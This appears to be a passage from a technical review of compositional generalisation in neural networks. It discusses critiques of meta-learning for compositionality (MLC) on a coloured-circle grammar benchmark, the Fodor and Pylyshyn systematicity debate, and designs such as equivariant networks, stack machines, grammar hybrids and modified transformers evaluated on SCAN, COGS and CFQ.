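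The grammars in these episodes are new, but most of their rules have forms that appeared in training. Willkomm and colleagues compared the function rules with those in training, ignoring which words and colours they used. In 178 of the 200 grammars, the three function rules had the same forms as a set of three in the training episodes. Another 21 grammars combined familiar forms in a new way, and only one contained a form absent from training. An earlier count by Woydt and colleagues, a team that shared several members with the later study, found 179 matching grammars instead of 178. For most queries, the network therefore only had to work out which words and colours filled a pattern it had practised.

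Accuracy also varied widely between kinds of query, which the average does not show. Both networks got over 99 per cent right when a string contained no function word, or when the last function applied took a single primitive, as "fep" does. When the last function took strings of any length on both sides, as "kiki" does, the transformer got 74.0 per cent right and the memory network 48.9 per cent. The four kinds of query on which both scored above 90 per cent made up about three quarters of the benchmark.

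Woydt and colleagues drew ten answers to each query from a released MLC network and found success rates of 41, 52 and 54 per cent on the three lowest-scoring episodes. In the worst one, a function word doubles the output of whatever comes before it and another triples it. Several study examples show what the tripling word does, but the doubling word occurs in only one, where it follows the tripling word and the output is six circles of the same colour. Since the tripling word accounts for three circles, the other word must double them, but the network often treated it as tripling too. The three released networks and the two that Willkomm and colleagues trained all scored between 37 and 42 per cent on this episode, so the failure was not specific to one training run. This episode was picked for its low score, though, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen, and the average suggests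 that they are rare on this benchmark.

Woydt and colleagues think the kind of error matters more than the number of errors. In another episode, the network regularly applied a function word to the two words on its right, when it should have applied it only to the first. They call this error systematic, because the network could be consistently following a wrong assumption. On a shorter string of similar structure, the network gave the intended answer only six times in ten. They consider such inconsistency the more serious failure and think a successful meta-learner should avoid it. They propose a network that can check the rules it has inferred against the study examples and correct them, whereas MLC trains a network to answer immediately.

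A bigger network would probably not help. Willkomm and colleagues raised accuracy from 22.1 to 93.4 per cent by lengthening the transformer's vectors from 32 to 128 numbers, but doubling the length again added only 2.1 points. More study examples could even lower accuracy. A transformer trained with 15 study examples per episode got 88 per cent of new queries right when the test supplied 25 examples, and 41 per cent when it supplied 40. A learner that inferred rules should not get worse with more evidence. However, this transformer receives the study examples and the query as one string, so adding examples also made the input longer than any it had been trained on, which may explain some of the drop. The transformer scored 69 per cent when trained without the copying task.

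Researchers had noticed this sensitivity to training details before MLC. Mitchell, Finn and Manning (2021), in *Challenges of Acquiring Compositional Inductive Biases via Meta-Learning*, tried several ways of constructing practice tasks and choosing study examples for SCAN. They concluded that existing methods were "brittle and difficult to interpret", and that results depended strongly on both choices. Finn had co-invented MAML, so this criticism came from within the field of meta-learning. *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines* (2020) offers a reason to expect such results. Meta-learning is itself a form of learning, so a network has an inductive bias about which learning strategies it acquires. If that bias favours the statistical patterns that rules leave behind, practising on rule-based tasks may not be enough to teach the network to look for rules.

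### New strings under the same rules

Goodale and Mascarenhas kept the language of the human experiment and its 14 study examples, and changed only the query. They tested the released network that Lake and Baroni had trained on correct answers alone and had described as perfectly systematic. Using Lake and Baroni's code, they generated 100 random strings and ran each one under every assignment of words and colours. The network answered 51 strings correctly under every assignment and 25 under none. For the other 24, whether it answered correctly depended on the assignment.

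One of their strings has the form "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep", where "zup" is the word that the study examples show only by itself. Since "kiki" swaps its two sides, the correct answer is YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW RED YELLOW RED. The network gave this answer in 46.1 per cent of the assignments. In about a quarter, it answered as if "blicket" applied to everything on its right, which would put a RED at each end. That is a possible way to group the words, but the grammar rules it out because "blicket" takes only single primitives. The remaining answers fitted no grouping.

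Goodale and Mascarenhas emphasise that the same network correctly answered a nearly identical string from Lake and Baroni's own test, "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep". They compare it to a person who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but not the same sentence with other names. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the answer to this string is six YELLOWs under either grouping of the words, so the network could get it right without knowing what "blicket" applies to. For the same reason, the string is poor evidence for Lake and Baroni's original claim.

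The choice of colours should not matter, since training reassigned them in every episode. Yet the network got the difficult string right 16.1 per cent of the time when the word that occurred only by itself meant yellow, compared with 62.1 per cent when it meant green. Lake suggested to Goodale and Mascarenhas that the fixed order of the study examples might be the cause. Shuffling the order raised accuracy from 46.1 to 64.5 per cent overall and from 16.1 to 41.4 per cent for yellow, so the first result had understated the network's ability. But yellow was still the hardest colour, and a learner that had found the rules would not need the examples in any particular order. Order also affects people's learning, but in the experiments with blocked and mixed examples it affected whether they found the rule at all.

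Query length also affects accuracy, even within the range covered in training. Training allowed inputs and outputs of up to eight symbols, but 69.3 per cent of training queries had only two to four words. As Willkomm and colleagues lengthened the queries from two words to eight, the transformer's accuracy fell from 98.4 to 64.5 per cent and the memory network's from 98.5 to 10.5 per cent. Both still copied at least 99 per cent of the study examples correctly, so they had not lost the information. Accuracy also declined when the grammar and study examples stayed the same and only the query grew, and even in strings made entirely of primitives, which only require the network to list the colours in order.

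They then separated length from structure with the rule for "kiki", which swaps its two sides. All the strings had seven words, and only the position of the function word changed. The transformer got 74 to 78 per cent right when one side was a single word, but only 36 to 51 per cent when both sides had several words. The rule is no more complicated in the second case. The transformer probably did worse because the short strings in training gave it less practice at moving two long pieces.

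The transformer's accuracy fell to 16.3 per cent with nine input words and below 1 per cent with ten or more, although the correct outputs still had at most eight symbols. When the correct output was longer than eight symbols, Willkomm and colleagues supplied the first eight and found that the probability of stopping there was at least 0.98 for both networks.

### Rules that training left out

In the human experiment, "fep" repeats a colour three times. Goodale and Mascarenhas replaced the three with other numbers. The network could handle two to eight repetitions, with accuracy falling as the number rose, but it failed at one, where "dax fep" means the same as "dax", and at nine. For these two rules, it could not even copy the study examples, whose answers were in its input.

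The failure at nine symbols is weak evidence about rules, because the limit of eight output symbols is enough to explain it. The limit does not explain the failure at one, which probably happened because every function in training had produced at least two symbols. To test for gaps within the range of lengths used in training, Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new networks on episodes without any rule that gives four symbols. These networks could not reliably repeat a colour four times, although they had been trained on rules with both shorter and longer outputs. Goodale and Mascarenhas would expect a person to fill that gap easily. In another version, they made rules of every length from two to eight equally common, and the network had trouble with repetition in general, possibly because a rule with a long output uses up the eight symbols and leaves no room for training on how to combine it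 with anything else.

Lake and Baroni had earlier reported a result that seems to conflict with this. They identified 26 rules that had not occurred in any training episode and built five new episodes around each. Three versions of MLC inferred and applied these rules with over 99 per cent accuracy. In one of the rules, a function word between "dax" and "wif" gives GREEN GREEN GREEN RED GREEN GREEN RED GREEN, and the network had to work out this whole unfamiliar pattern from its study examples. But all 26 rules had eight-symbol outputs, the longest that training allowed, and every query applied the new rule once to single words.

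Willkomm and colleagues explain why the network can pass one of these tests and fail the other. They inserted rules of different kinds into new episodes and showed each kind equally often in the study examples. As a control, they paired the form "u₁ F u₂", a function word between two primitives, with 19 patterns of seven symbols that had occurred in training only with other forms. They then changed single properties that the meta-grammar keeps fixed.

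| Rule in the study examples | Accuracy on new strings |
|---|---|
| Familiar form with a familiar seven-symbol pattern | 96% transformer, 90% memory network |
| Familiar form with a seven-symbol pattern that is new to it | 95% transformer, 89% memory network |
| Function word in an unfamiliar position, three arguments, or one argument left out of the output | 13–45% across both networks |
| Function that outputs a single symbol | 1–34% across both networks |

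Some of the low scores reflect a failure to copy the study examples rather than a failure to generalise from them. When the function word came before or after both of its arguments, the transformer could copy only 68 to 69 per cent of the study examples. But accuracy on new strings was also low for rules whose study examples the transformer copied more than 90 per cent of the time.

Primitives gave an even clearer result. In training, every primitive stands for one colour. Willkomm and colleagues built episodes in which a primitive can stand for two, such as one where "dax" means BLUE YELLOW. The study examples never show "dax" by itself, but the longer strings that contain it make its meaning certain. Both networks copied all the study examples of one such episode perfectly, yet answered the query "dax" with a single colour. Across the whole test, they recovered every hidden meaning that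 was one colour and none that were two colours.

This makes the difference between inferring a rule and recombining known forms more concrete. A network that infers a rule works out what a word does from the examples and can then apply it wherever the word occurs. A network that recombines known forms matches the examples to forms it has practised and puts the new words and colours into them. Either method will handle the 26 new rules, because each needs only a new arrangement of two symbols. But a network that recombines should fail when a rule requires a form that did not occur in training, however clearly the examples show it, and the table shows this pattern. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri traced a circuit that works in much this way in a smaller network, which also failed when the function word came first. The result also fits the coverage principle, which holds that transformers generalise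 largely by exchanging fragments that have occurred in shared contexts.

### Two rules in one string

All the rules in the last test of Willkomm and colleagues have forms that are common in training, and every string fits within eight symbols. One function reverses the order of its two sides, as "kiki" does. The other keeps the order and simply joins the outputs of its two sides. Call it "gazzer". Suppose that "kiki" comes earlier in the hidden grammar, so that one splits the string at "kiki" first, and take the query "dax kiki wif gazzer lug kiki zup":

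1. ⟦dax kiki wif gazzer lug kiki zup⟧ → ⟦zup⟧ ⟦dax kiki wif gazzer lug⟧, by the rule for "kiki".
2. ⟦dax kiki wif gazzer lug⟧ → ⟦wif gazzer lug⟧ ⟦dax⟧, by the same rule.
3. ⟦wif gazzer lug⟧ → ⟦wif⟧ ⟦lug⟧, by the rule for "gazzer".

The output is YELLOW GREEN BLUE RED. Splitting at the other "kiki" first gives the same result.

The 14 study examples showed the meaning of every primitive, each function used once, each function with an argument of more than one word, and both ways of mixing the two functions in a shorter string. To make sure the examples were sufficient, the researchers listed every grammar that the meta-grammar can generate and that fits the examples, and checked that all of these grammars gave the same answer to the query. The transformer copied every study example correctly but got none of the queries of this type right.

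They also split each of these queries into two parts and tested each part separately, with the same study examples. In the string above, the inner part could be "dax kiki wif gazzer lug", whose output is GREEN BLUE RED. The outer part is then "wif lug dax kiki zup", in which primitives with the same output replace the inner part. The transformer got both parts right in 98.8 per cent of cases. When "gazzer" came earlier in the grammar and the string used it on both sides of "kiki", the transformer got both parts right every time but the whole string right 2.6 per cent of the time.

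Length cannot be the cause, since the transformer gave perfect answers to strings of the same length with "kiki" in all three places. For 80.5 per cent of the mixed queries, it repeated one rule and gave the answer that would be right if "gazzer" were another "kiki", which here would be YELLOW BLUE GREEN RED. The released network trained only on correct answers behaved in the same way, so the human-style mistakes in MLC's ordinary training are not responsible. The memory network got both parts right in only 6.9 and 17.1 per cent of cases, so its failure on whole strings proves little.

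The same problem appeared in a milder form with shorter strings containing one "kiki" and one "gazzer". The transformer got 89.9 to 100 per cent of new queries right when the study examples included both words in the same order as the query. When the examples showed only the opposite order, it got 84.1 to 86.7 per cent right if "kiki" came earlier in the grammar, but only 5.1 to 12.4 per cent if "gazzer" came earlier.

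In this test, a learner can handle the parts but not the whole, which is close to what most people mean by a failure of systematicity. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* objects to definitions based only on whether correct answers to the parts go with a correct answer to the whole. The survey argues that one cannot judge whether a model recombines parts systematically without knowing what the parts are and in which contexts they occurred during training. Willkomm and colleagues can meet this objection because they counted what the training data contained. Both rules were common in that data, but 76.5 per cent of training queries used at most one function, so the network had little practice with chains of three.

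More practice with chains might therefore fix this failure. Willkomm and colleagues expect that the network would learn one more structure but still could not work out the next one. They see the same dependence in *Compositional-ARC*, whose network did badly without the two-step examples. Training on a wider range of grammars would test their prediction directly, by showing whether the gap closes or only moves to longer chains.

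### How much Lake and Baroni had claimed

Lake and Baroni had given readers reason to expect several of these failures by saying that MLC should succeed only on episodes like those in training. Their supplement adds that the network must be optimised for the kinds of generalisation it will face. Rules with nine repetitions, function words in new positions and inputs of ten words all lie outside training, so MLC's failures on them are hardly an objection to it, since its inventors predicted them.

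Other results are harder to dismiss. Goodale and Mascarenhas used the study examples from the human experiment and found that the network never got 25 of the 100 strings right. The decline between two and eight words, the difference between one long side and two, and the chains of "kiki" and "gazzer" all involve practised lengths and forms. Willkomm and colleagues stress that the chains test systematicity, which Lake and Baroni claimed for MLC, whereas the failures on longer strings concern productivity, which Lake and Baroni had put aside.

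Lake and Baroni also compared MLC with people, but nobody has given people these new tests. In the original experiment, people got about a fifth of the answers wrong, and they may also find some of the hard strings difficult. Willkomm and colleagues say their work does not test whether MLC errs where people err. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better, especially with the missing four-fold rule, and think it is up to MLC's supporters to find out. The closest human evidence is the experiment with cartoon cars, where people did well, but the task chained only two functions.

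A fair comparison would also have to specify how people and the transformer may answer. A person can work through "dax kiki wif gazzer lug kiki zup" one step at a time and check the result against the examples. The transformer answers straight away and, as Willkomm and colleagues note, has no access to its answers to other queries. It might do much better if it were trained to write down the inner result first, which is close to what Woydt and colleagues recommend, but the test would then no longer measure MLC in its current form.

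Lake, Baroni and Irie do not appear to have published a direct reply to any of these papers. Irie and Lake come closest in their case for incentives and practice. They do not discuss these failures, but they accept the principle behind many of them, that a meta-learned skill will probably not carry over to very different problems. They call it an open challenge to build a further level of meta-learning that would carry the skill from one kind of problem to another, and think this may require ever larger models and more varied problems. They assume that models need broader practice, while the critics doubt that any breadth would be enough. No experiment so far has varied the breadth of the grammars enough to settle this.

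The benchmark scores have also been used in other debates. In 2026, the neuroscientists Riveland, Pouget and Driscoll proposed a "compositionality continuum" for studying brains and networks. According to Willkomm and colleagues, its two axes describe how a system is built neurally, yet the proposal places meta-learned transformers high on both because of their scores in Lake and Baroni's tests. Willkomm and colleagues object that such scores cannot show where a system belongs on the continuum, because a network may reach them without having learned the rules.

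### Whether behaviour could answer Fodor and Pylyshyn

A later version of MLC that passed every test above would support Lake and Baroni's claim to have answered the 1988 challenge only if that challenge was about behaviour. But Fodor and Pylyshyn had already granted that a network could behave systematically. Goodale and Mascarenhas therefore argue that Lake and Baroni show at most that training can produce systematic behaviour, without explaining what guarantees it or why it emerges.

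Goodale and Mascarenhas consider and reject one possible reply, that people also make mistakes unrelated to their grasp of the rules, so networks need only be as systematic as people are in practice. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, which tiredness or distraction can disturb. If Lake and Baroni's model is a model of competence, the version trained only on correct answers should be free of these disturbances, but Goodale and Mascarenhas found the failures in that version. If it is only meant to reproduce human performance, it may be a good model of that, but Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge was not about imitation.

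The critics disagree about what evidence would contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn. Woydt and colleagues accept that a single network with compositional abilities would not, but they think a training method that reliably produced such networks would contradict the main point of the 1988 paper. On this view, behaviour can matter a great deal if training produces it reliably. MLC does not meet that standard either. Lake and Baroni report that some training runs fail. Across their ten runs, accuracy on the human task had a standard deviation of 8.2 points, although it hardly varied on the validation episodes.

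Willkomm and colleagues rank evidence of systematicity in three levels. Scores on episodes like those in training are the weakest, and tests that deliberately change lengths and rules are stronger. The strongest evidence would be an explicit grammar, recovered from the network's internal computations, that accounts for its answers. Failing tests at the second level is enough to refute a claim of systematicity, but passing them would not establish it. The circuits that researchers have traced so far do not reach the third level because each explains only a single task, such as one use of one function, rather than a whole grammar.

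Meta-learning might also provide the missing explanation. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) points out that a meta-trained network contains two learning processes, a slow one that changes the weights and a fast one that works on the examples in the input. The fast process can be biased towards compositional rules even though the slow one is not, and this requires no explicit symbols. Russin, McGrath, Pavlick and Frank (2024), in *Is human compositionality meta-learned?*, ask whether the human ability could have a similar origin. If it did, people would be systematic because a lifetime of language and problem-solving, or evolution before it, had rewarded them for it. That would explain why there are no minds with gaps, without assuming a built-in symbolic system.

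The weakness of this explanation is that it makes systematicity depend on what the practice contained. Leaving one kind of rule out of training produced networks that could repeat a colour three or five times but not four. These networks are a small example of the gapped minds that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought impossible in people. A defender of the meta-learning account would have to show either that human experience has no such gaps or that broader practice enables learners to handle kinds of rules they never practised. A critic would have to show that people with comparable gaps in their experience can still handle the missing kinds of rules, as Goodale and Mascarenhas expect.

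Goodale and Mascarenhas leave open that networks could explain systematicity. They note that Smolensky accepted the demand for such an explanation in the 1980s and tried to meet it with representations that bind each word to its role. They judge that accounts of this kind have so far always relied on strong constraints on the network's design, which a standard transformer trained by MLC lacks.

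## Building structure into the network's design

Researchers have built many networks with strong design constraints, mostly between 2019 and 2021 and mostly to pass SCAN. Each design fixes part of the solution before training starts, such as which words are interchangeable or where to store an intermediate result. A high score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the designer built in.

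### Networks that treat all verbs alike

In SCAN, swapping two verbs in a command should swap the matching actions in the output and change nothing else. A function with this property is equivariant. If $f$ turns commands into actions, and $g$ rearranges the verbs in a command and the matching actions in an output, then

$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

In 2020, Gordon, Lopez-Paz and colleagues proposed in *Permutation Equivariant Models for Compositional Generalization in Language* that compositionality in language is a form of equivariance, and built recurrent networks that are equivariant whatever their weights. For the add-jump test, they used rotations of the four verbs. One rotation changes "walk" to "jump", "jump" to "run", "run" to "look" and "look" to "walk", and changes the actions to match. If the network learns in training that "walk twice and look" gives WALK WALK LOOK, it must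 also answer "jump twice and walk" with JUMP JUMP WALK, although it has never seen "jump" combined with other words. A SCAN command has at most two verbs, so at least two of the four rotations of any test command don't contain "jump", and these are in the training set.

The network keeps a separate set of activity for each rotation, and rotating the input verbs only changes the order of these sets. A simpler construction gives the same guarantee for any network $f$:

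$$F(x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} g^{-1} \cdot f(g \cdot x)$$

Here $G$ is the group of rearrangements, $|G|$ is their number, and $g^{-1}$ undoes $g$. A program runs the network on every rearranged version of the command, undoes the rearrangement in each output, and averages the resulting probabilities. If you rotate the verbs in $x$ first, the sum has the same terms in a different order, each with the rotation applied, so $F$ is equivariant. The network has to run once for every rearrangement, which is why earlier work on pre-trained language models had used only small groups, according to *Efficient Model-Agnostic Multi-Group Equivariant Networks* (2023). The method in that paper needs less computation, and it handled a group of eight on an extended version of SCAN.

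Gordon and colleagues' network scored 99.1 per cent on add jump and 92.0 per cent on around right, where the useful swap is between left and right. It scored 15.9 per cent on the length split, no better than ordinary networks, because swapping words never makes a command longer. MLC's shuffles have the same limitation. *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) points out that MLC also encodes equivariance between verbs, but through its training examples rather than its design.

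This design comes close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, within its narrow range. A network that obeys the equation cannot interpret "walk twice" correctly and fail on "jump twice". But the guarantee covers only the swaps the designer built in. *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* notes that someone has to specify in advance which input words and output symbols correspond. This is easy for SCAN, which has four verbs with one action each, but an English verb can have several meanings and share only some of its uses with other verbs.

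*Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment* (2022) describes a later network that first matches each output symbol to the input word it comes from, regardless of which verb is in that position, and then translates the words. In principle, one training command can then cover a number of new commands that grows exponentially, whereas in earlier equivariant networks the number was constant.

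Two designs from 2019 need no list of interchangeable words. Syntactic attention computes two vectors for each input word, one from the word alone and one that also depends on its neighbours. The decoder uses the second vector only to compute attention, so the choice of output symbol depends on the word itself. "Jump" should then give JUMP in any context. Accuracy averaged 91.0 per cent on add jump, with wide variation between runs, and 28.9 per cent on around right. A nearly identical design called CGPS also limits how much information the vectors can carry, which made the results more stable. It got 98.8 per cent on add jump, 83.2 per cent on around right and 20.3 per cent on length.

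### Machines that store intermediate results

To pass the length split, a system must apply a rule to the result of another rule as many times as the command requires. Two designs from 2020 use a conventional program to do this and neural networks to choose the program's next step.

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization via Neural-Symbolic Stack Machines*, used a stack, a pile of frames where only the top one is open for work. The machine has seven instructions. It can move the next input word into the top frame, replace that frame's contents with output symbols, open a new frame, or close the top frame and pass its contents to the one below. Two more instructions join existing pieces in any order and can repeat them, and the last one ends the run. At each step, a neural network receives the next word, the top two frames and a small memory, and chooses an instruction.

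While processing the command "jump around right", the machine at one point holds JUMP as item 0, the word "around" as item 1 and a right turn as item 2. The network chooses a joining instruction with the numbers 2 and 0, which produces a right turn followed by a JUMP. Another joining instruction can then repeat this pair four times. The network makes a series of small choices, each of which depends only on the part of the command being processed, so it never has to produce a long output itself.

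The training examples didn't show which instructions to choose, so a search looked for a series of instructions that produced the correct output, starting with the shortest commands. Reading the whole command and then writing the whole output at once would always work but is useless, so Chen and colleagues limited how many symbols the network could write at once (two for SCAN). A series can also produce the right output using wrong rules. "Walk after jump" should give JUMP WALK, but a machine that translates "walk" as JUMP and "jump" as WALK and ignores "after" gives the same output. The search avoided most such accidents by giving priority to rules that had worked on shorter commands.

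The network also sorted words into categories. If two commands led to the same series of instructions and differed only in the details, words in matching positions went into the same category. This grouped "twice" with "thrice", which was important for the length split, where training includes "around right twice" but not "around right thrice". Without categories, the network could treat "right thrice" as a unit and turn "jump around right thrice" into 16 actions instead of 24. Two of five such runs still got everything right, but the other three fell to about 20 per cent accuracy.

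With categories, all five runs scored 100 per cent on the add-jump, around-right and length splits. The machine also learned the coloured-circle language perfectly from its 14 study examples, with no practice on other grammars. MLC needed 100,000 practice episodes for this, but Chen and colleagues had built in by hand much of what such practice teaches, including that outputs are built from pieces and that a function applies to a finished piece. On the English-to-French test with "daxy", all the machine's translations were acceptable, whereas the ordinary network had got one of eight sentences right. After training on programs of about ten symbols in a small programming language, the machine could also parse programs of 5,000 symbols. Chen and colleagues left more natural inputs to future work.

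Liu, An and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization by Learning Analytical Expressions*, used variables instead of a stack. One network, the Composer, finds a part of the command that is ready for translation. Another, the Solver, translates it, and a memory holds the result under the name of a variable. For "run opposite left after walk twice", the process goes as follows:

1. After the first few steps, the memory holds two left turns and a RUN under x, and WALK under y. The command is now "x after y twice".
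2. The Composer picks out "y twice". The Solver translates it as Y Y, the output stored under y, two times over.
3. Filling in WALK gives WALK WALK, which becomes the new value of y. The command is now "x after y".
4. The Solver translates this as Y X. The final output is WALK WALK, two left turns and RUN.

Because "y twice" looks the same whatever y contains, the rule for "twice" applies automatically to any verb or phrase. The two networks learned together through reinforcement learning, with a reward for overlap between their output and the correct one. A second reward favoured translations made only of variables, so that learning "x twice" earned more reward than learning "jump twice" as a whole. Without this second reward, accuracy on "around right" fell from 100 per cent to zero.

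The full system scored 100 per cent on every SCAN test, including the splits with maximum compound divergence, where a transformer had scored about 1 per cent. After training on commands with at most two "and"s, it was also perfect on commands with up to nine. It learned only if training went from short commands to long ones. When it was trained on all commands at once, it failed even on the random split, because random guesses at long commands almost never earned a reward. Liu and colleagues left other benchmarks to future work.

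### From SCAN to questions that people wrote

A design helps on SCAN by ruling out wrong generalisations, but it can also rule out right ones in another language. Syntactic attention and CGPS assume that every output symbol comes from an input word. That is true of SCAN, but the database queries in CFQ contain symbols, such as SELECT, that don't correspond to any word in the question. To run CGPS on CFQ, *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* had to add extra symbols to the start of every question. The network scored 7.1 per cent on the splits with maximum compound divergence, compared with 17.8 per cent for an ordinary transformer. A network designed for algorithms such as multiplication scored at most 56.6 per cent even on a random split of CFQ, where ordinary networks do well.

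Only these two specialised designs were tested. The stack machine and the Composer–Solver system came out at about the same time, and *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* expected that both the Composer–Solver system and a program-writing system would need substantial changes before they could run on CFQ. That SCAN designs seldom transfer is therefore partly a finding and partly a result of how few were tested.

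In *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020) made the comparison on questions written by people. They also built a hybrid in which a grammar answers the questions it covers and T5, a pre-trained language model from Google, answers the rest.

A program infers the grammar from the training examples. It starts with one rule per example, which fits the data perfectly but covers nothing else, and then looks for more general rules that make the grammar shorter. The measure it tries to reduce is

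$$L = l_N C_N + l_T C_T - \sum_{(x,y)} \log_2 \frac{|Z_{x,y}|}{|Z_{x,*}|}$$

$C_N$ is the number of variables in the rules, $C_T$ is the number of ordinary symbols, and $l_N$ and $l_T$ are the weights on these counts. $Z_{x,*}$ is the set of all ways the grammar can derive an output from input $x$, and $Z_{x,y}$ contains those that give the correct output $y$. The last term is zero if every derivation is correct and grows as the grammar becomes more ambiguous.

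Suppose the training set consists of "walk", "run", "walk twice" and "run twice" with their outputs. A grammar with a separate rule for each example contains 12 symbols. Replacing the two longer rules with a single rule that turns "x twice" into X X reduces the grammar to 8 symbols, and it still derives all four examples. The smaller grammar also gives the right output for "jump twice" once it has a rule for "jump". A neural network then learns to choose between derivations when a sentence has more than one.

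The table gives exact-match accuracy in per cent on SCAN and on GeoQuery, a set of questions about US geography. The last column shows results on a split for which Shaw and colleagues maximised compound divergence. They measured divergence on the outputs alone, because there is no record of the rules behind a question written by a person.

| System | SCAN, add jump | SCAN, length | GeoQuery, standard split | GeoQuery, length | GeoQuery, new compounds |
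|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic attention | 91.0 | 15.2 | 77.5 | 23.6 | 0.0 |
| CGPS | 98.8 | 20.3 | 62.1 | 9.3 | 32.3 |
| T5 (220 million weights) | 99.5 | 14.4 | 92.9 | 39.1 | 54.3 |
| Grammar alone | 100 | 100 | 76.8 | 37.4 | 41.1 |
| Grammar with T5 | 100 | 100 | 92.9 | 52.2 | 56.6 |

CGPS beat T5 on SCAN's length split but did far worse on GeoQuery's, so a good rank on SCAN is weak evidence that a model will handle questions written by people. T5 nearly solved SCAN's "add jump" split without any special design for compositional generalisation, presumably because it had already learned from its pre-training text that "jump" behaves like "walk".

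The hybrid benefits because the grammar is usually right when it gives an answer. On the GeoQuery split with new compounds, the grammar answered only 43.7 per cent of questions, but 94.1 per cent of those answers were correct. It can't answer more because it needs the exact words and patterns of its rules. On Spider, where the output is the database language SQL, the grammar answered at most 1.5 per cent of the questions, and the hybrid did no better than T5. Phrases of an English question often don't correspond to connected pieces of an SQL query, so rules that translate one phrase at a time rarely apply. Some built-in structure helped on human questions, but only when a general network could take over where the grammar failed.

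### Small changes to an ordinary transformer

Researchers may also have underestimated ordinary networks by training them badly. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) retrained the transformer on COGS, where Kim and Linzen had reported 35 per cent accuracy. The original training stopped as soon as performance on ordinary test sentences levelled off, which happened early because these sentences are easy. When Csordás and colleagues trained the same model for longer, accuracy reached 65 per cent. A lower, constant learning rate and changes such as weaker position codes relative to the word vectors raised it to 81 per cent. Stopping too soon therefore caused nearly half of the reported errors. This supports the guess that longer training explains much of the gap between Kim and Linzen's transformer and Lake and Baroni's later one.

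Csordás and colleagues also changed how the network represents word order. The standard transformer adds a code to each word for its absolute position, such as "fifth in the sentence". With relative positions, attention depends on the distance between two words, such as "two places to the left", and works the same way anywhere in the sentence. They combined this with using the same weights in every layer. In an ordinary transformer, a layer cannot perform an operation that only another layer has learned, so the network may fail when familiar operations come in a new order.

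The experiments used PCFG as well as SCAN, COGS and CFQ. In PCFG, commands such as "reverse" and "copy" apply to lists of symbols. The table compares the best transformer in the experiments with earlier results.

| Test | Earlier transformer | Best changed transformer |
|---|---|---|
| COGS | 35% | 81% |
| PCFG, new combinations | 72% | 96% |
| PCFG, longer commands | 50% | 85% |
| SCAN length, training on up to 26 actions | 0% | 100% |
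| SCAN length, training on up to 22 actions | 0% | 20% |
| CFQ, maximum compound divergence | 19% | 20% |

The two SCAN rows show two causes of failure. Networks with absolute positions learn to stop at the lengths seen in training, and relative positions largely fix this. But the usual limit of 22 actions also keeps some combinations out of training, and these make up 80 per cent of the test. When the limit is high enough to include them, the modified transformer has perfect accuracy. Its remaining failure on the standard split is therefore mostly a failure to combine rules in new ways, which neither change fixes. The same failure appears on CFQ, where every split is built to contain new compounds.

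These gains may be slightly too high, because the benchmarks had no separate examples for comparing settings and Csordás and colleagues had to compare them on the test set. They asked for future benchmarks to include a separate set for this purpose. The 65 per cent on COGS doesn't have this problem, since it came from removing a step rather than from choosing the best of several options.

Ontañón, Ainslie and colleagues (2021), in *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks*, tried similar changes on twelve tasks with small transformers. Average accuracy rose from 13.7 per cent to 35.4 with relative positions, to 40.3 with a further variant and a decoder that can copy symbols straight from the input, and to 52.7 with bigger networks and shared layers. The gains varied widely between tasks. Relative positions raised accuracy on adding numbers longer than those in training from 0.5 to 98.8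 per cent, and copying roughly trebled the score on COGS in the network with absolute positions. Shared layers helped on PCFG but usually hurt on COGS. None of the networks got more than 1.7 per cent on SCAN's add-jump split, which fits the view that the training data there shows too little about "jump". The best way to encode positions may also depend on the type of network. *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (2024) cites a 2023 experiment in which transformers with only a decoder did better on SCAN, copying and reversing when they had no position codes.

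Changing the output helped most on COGS. The network labelled each word, for example with its role and the word it depends on, and a program assembled the logical formula from the labels. Accuracy reached 78.4 per cent overall and 23 to 68 per cent on the three structural types, where networks that wrote the formula themselves had scored zero. Ontañón and colleagues concluded that the encoder may analyse new sentences correctly while the decoder fails to write out the result. However, someone who knew the format of the formulas had to design the labels. A similar change, also specific to its benchmark, raised accuracy on CFQ from about 30 to 55.5 per cent.

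### Assembling a network from parts

The designs described so far use the same network for every input. A modular design builds a different network for each input from a shared set of parts. Neural module networks, which Jacob Andreas and colleagues introduced in 2016, do this for questions about images. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", one module marks the circles in the image, another shifts the marked area upwards, and a third marks the red things. A fourth keeps the overlap between the two areas, and a fifth answers yes or no. A conventional parser supplies the grammar of the question, which determines how the modules are arranged. The modules train together on the final answers, so they don't need separate labels for concepts such as "circle".

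Since the "above" module receives only a marked area, it should work equally well for shapes that never occurred together in training. In 2019, Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues found that modular networks generalised to new pairs of objects much more systematically than general designs if their modules were connected in a suitable layout. When the network had to learn the layout itself, it often settled on an unsuitable one. The advantage therefore came largely from the parser or person who chose the connections.

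Modular meta-learning, which Ferran Alet, Tomás Lozano-Pérez and Leslie Kaelbling proposed in 2018, replaces the parser with a search. The system trains a small library of modules on many tasks. For each task, a search tries different ways of connecting them, and gradient descent improves the modules in the best arrangement found. For a new task, the system keeps the modules fixed and searches only for a new arrangement. As in MLC, the network practises on many small problems, but it can recombine only the modules in its library, and a designer must specify how they may connect.

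An ordinary transformer may already contain something similar. Simon Schug and colleagues argued this in *Attention as a Hypernetwork*, a conference paper of 2025. A hypernetwork is a network that produces the weights of another one. Attention with several heads can be written in the same form. If head $h$ gives position $j$ the proportion $a^h_{ij}$ and multiplies its vector $x_j$ by a matrix $M_h$, then position $i$ receives

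$$\sum_j \Big( \sum_h a^h_{ij} M_h \Big) x_j$$

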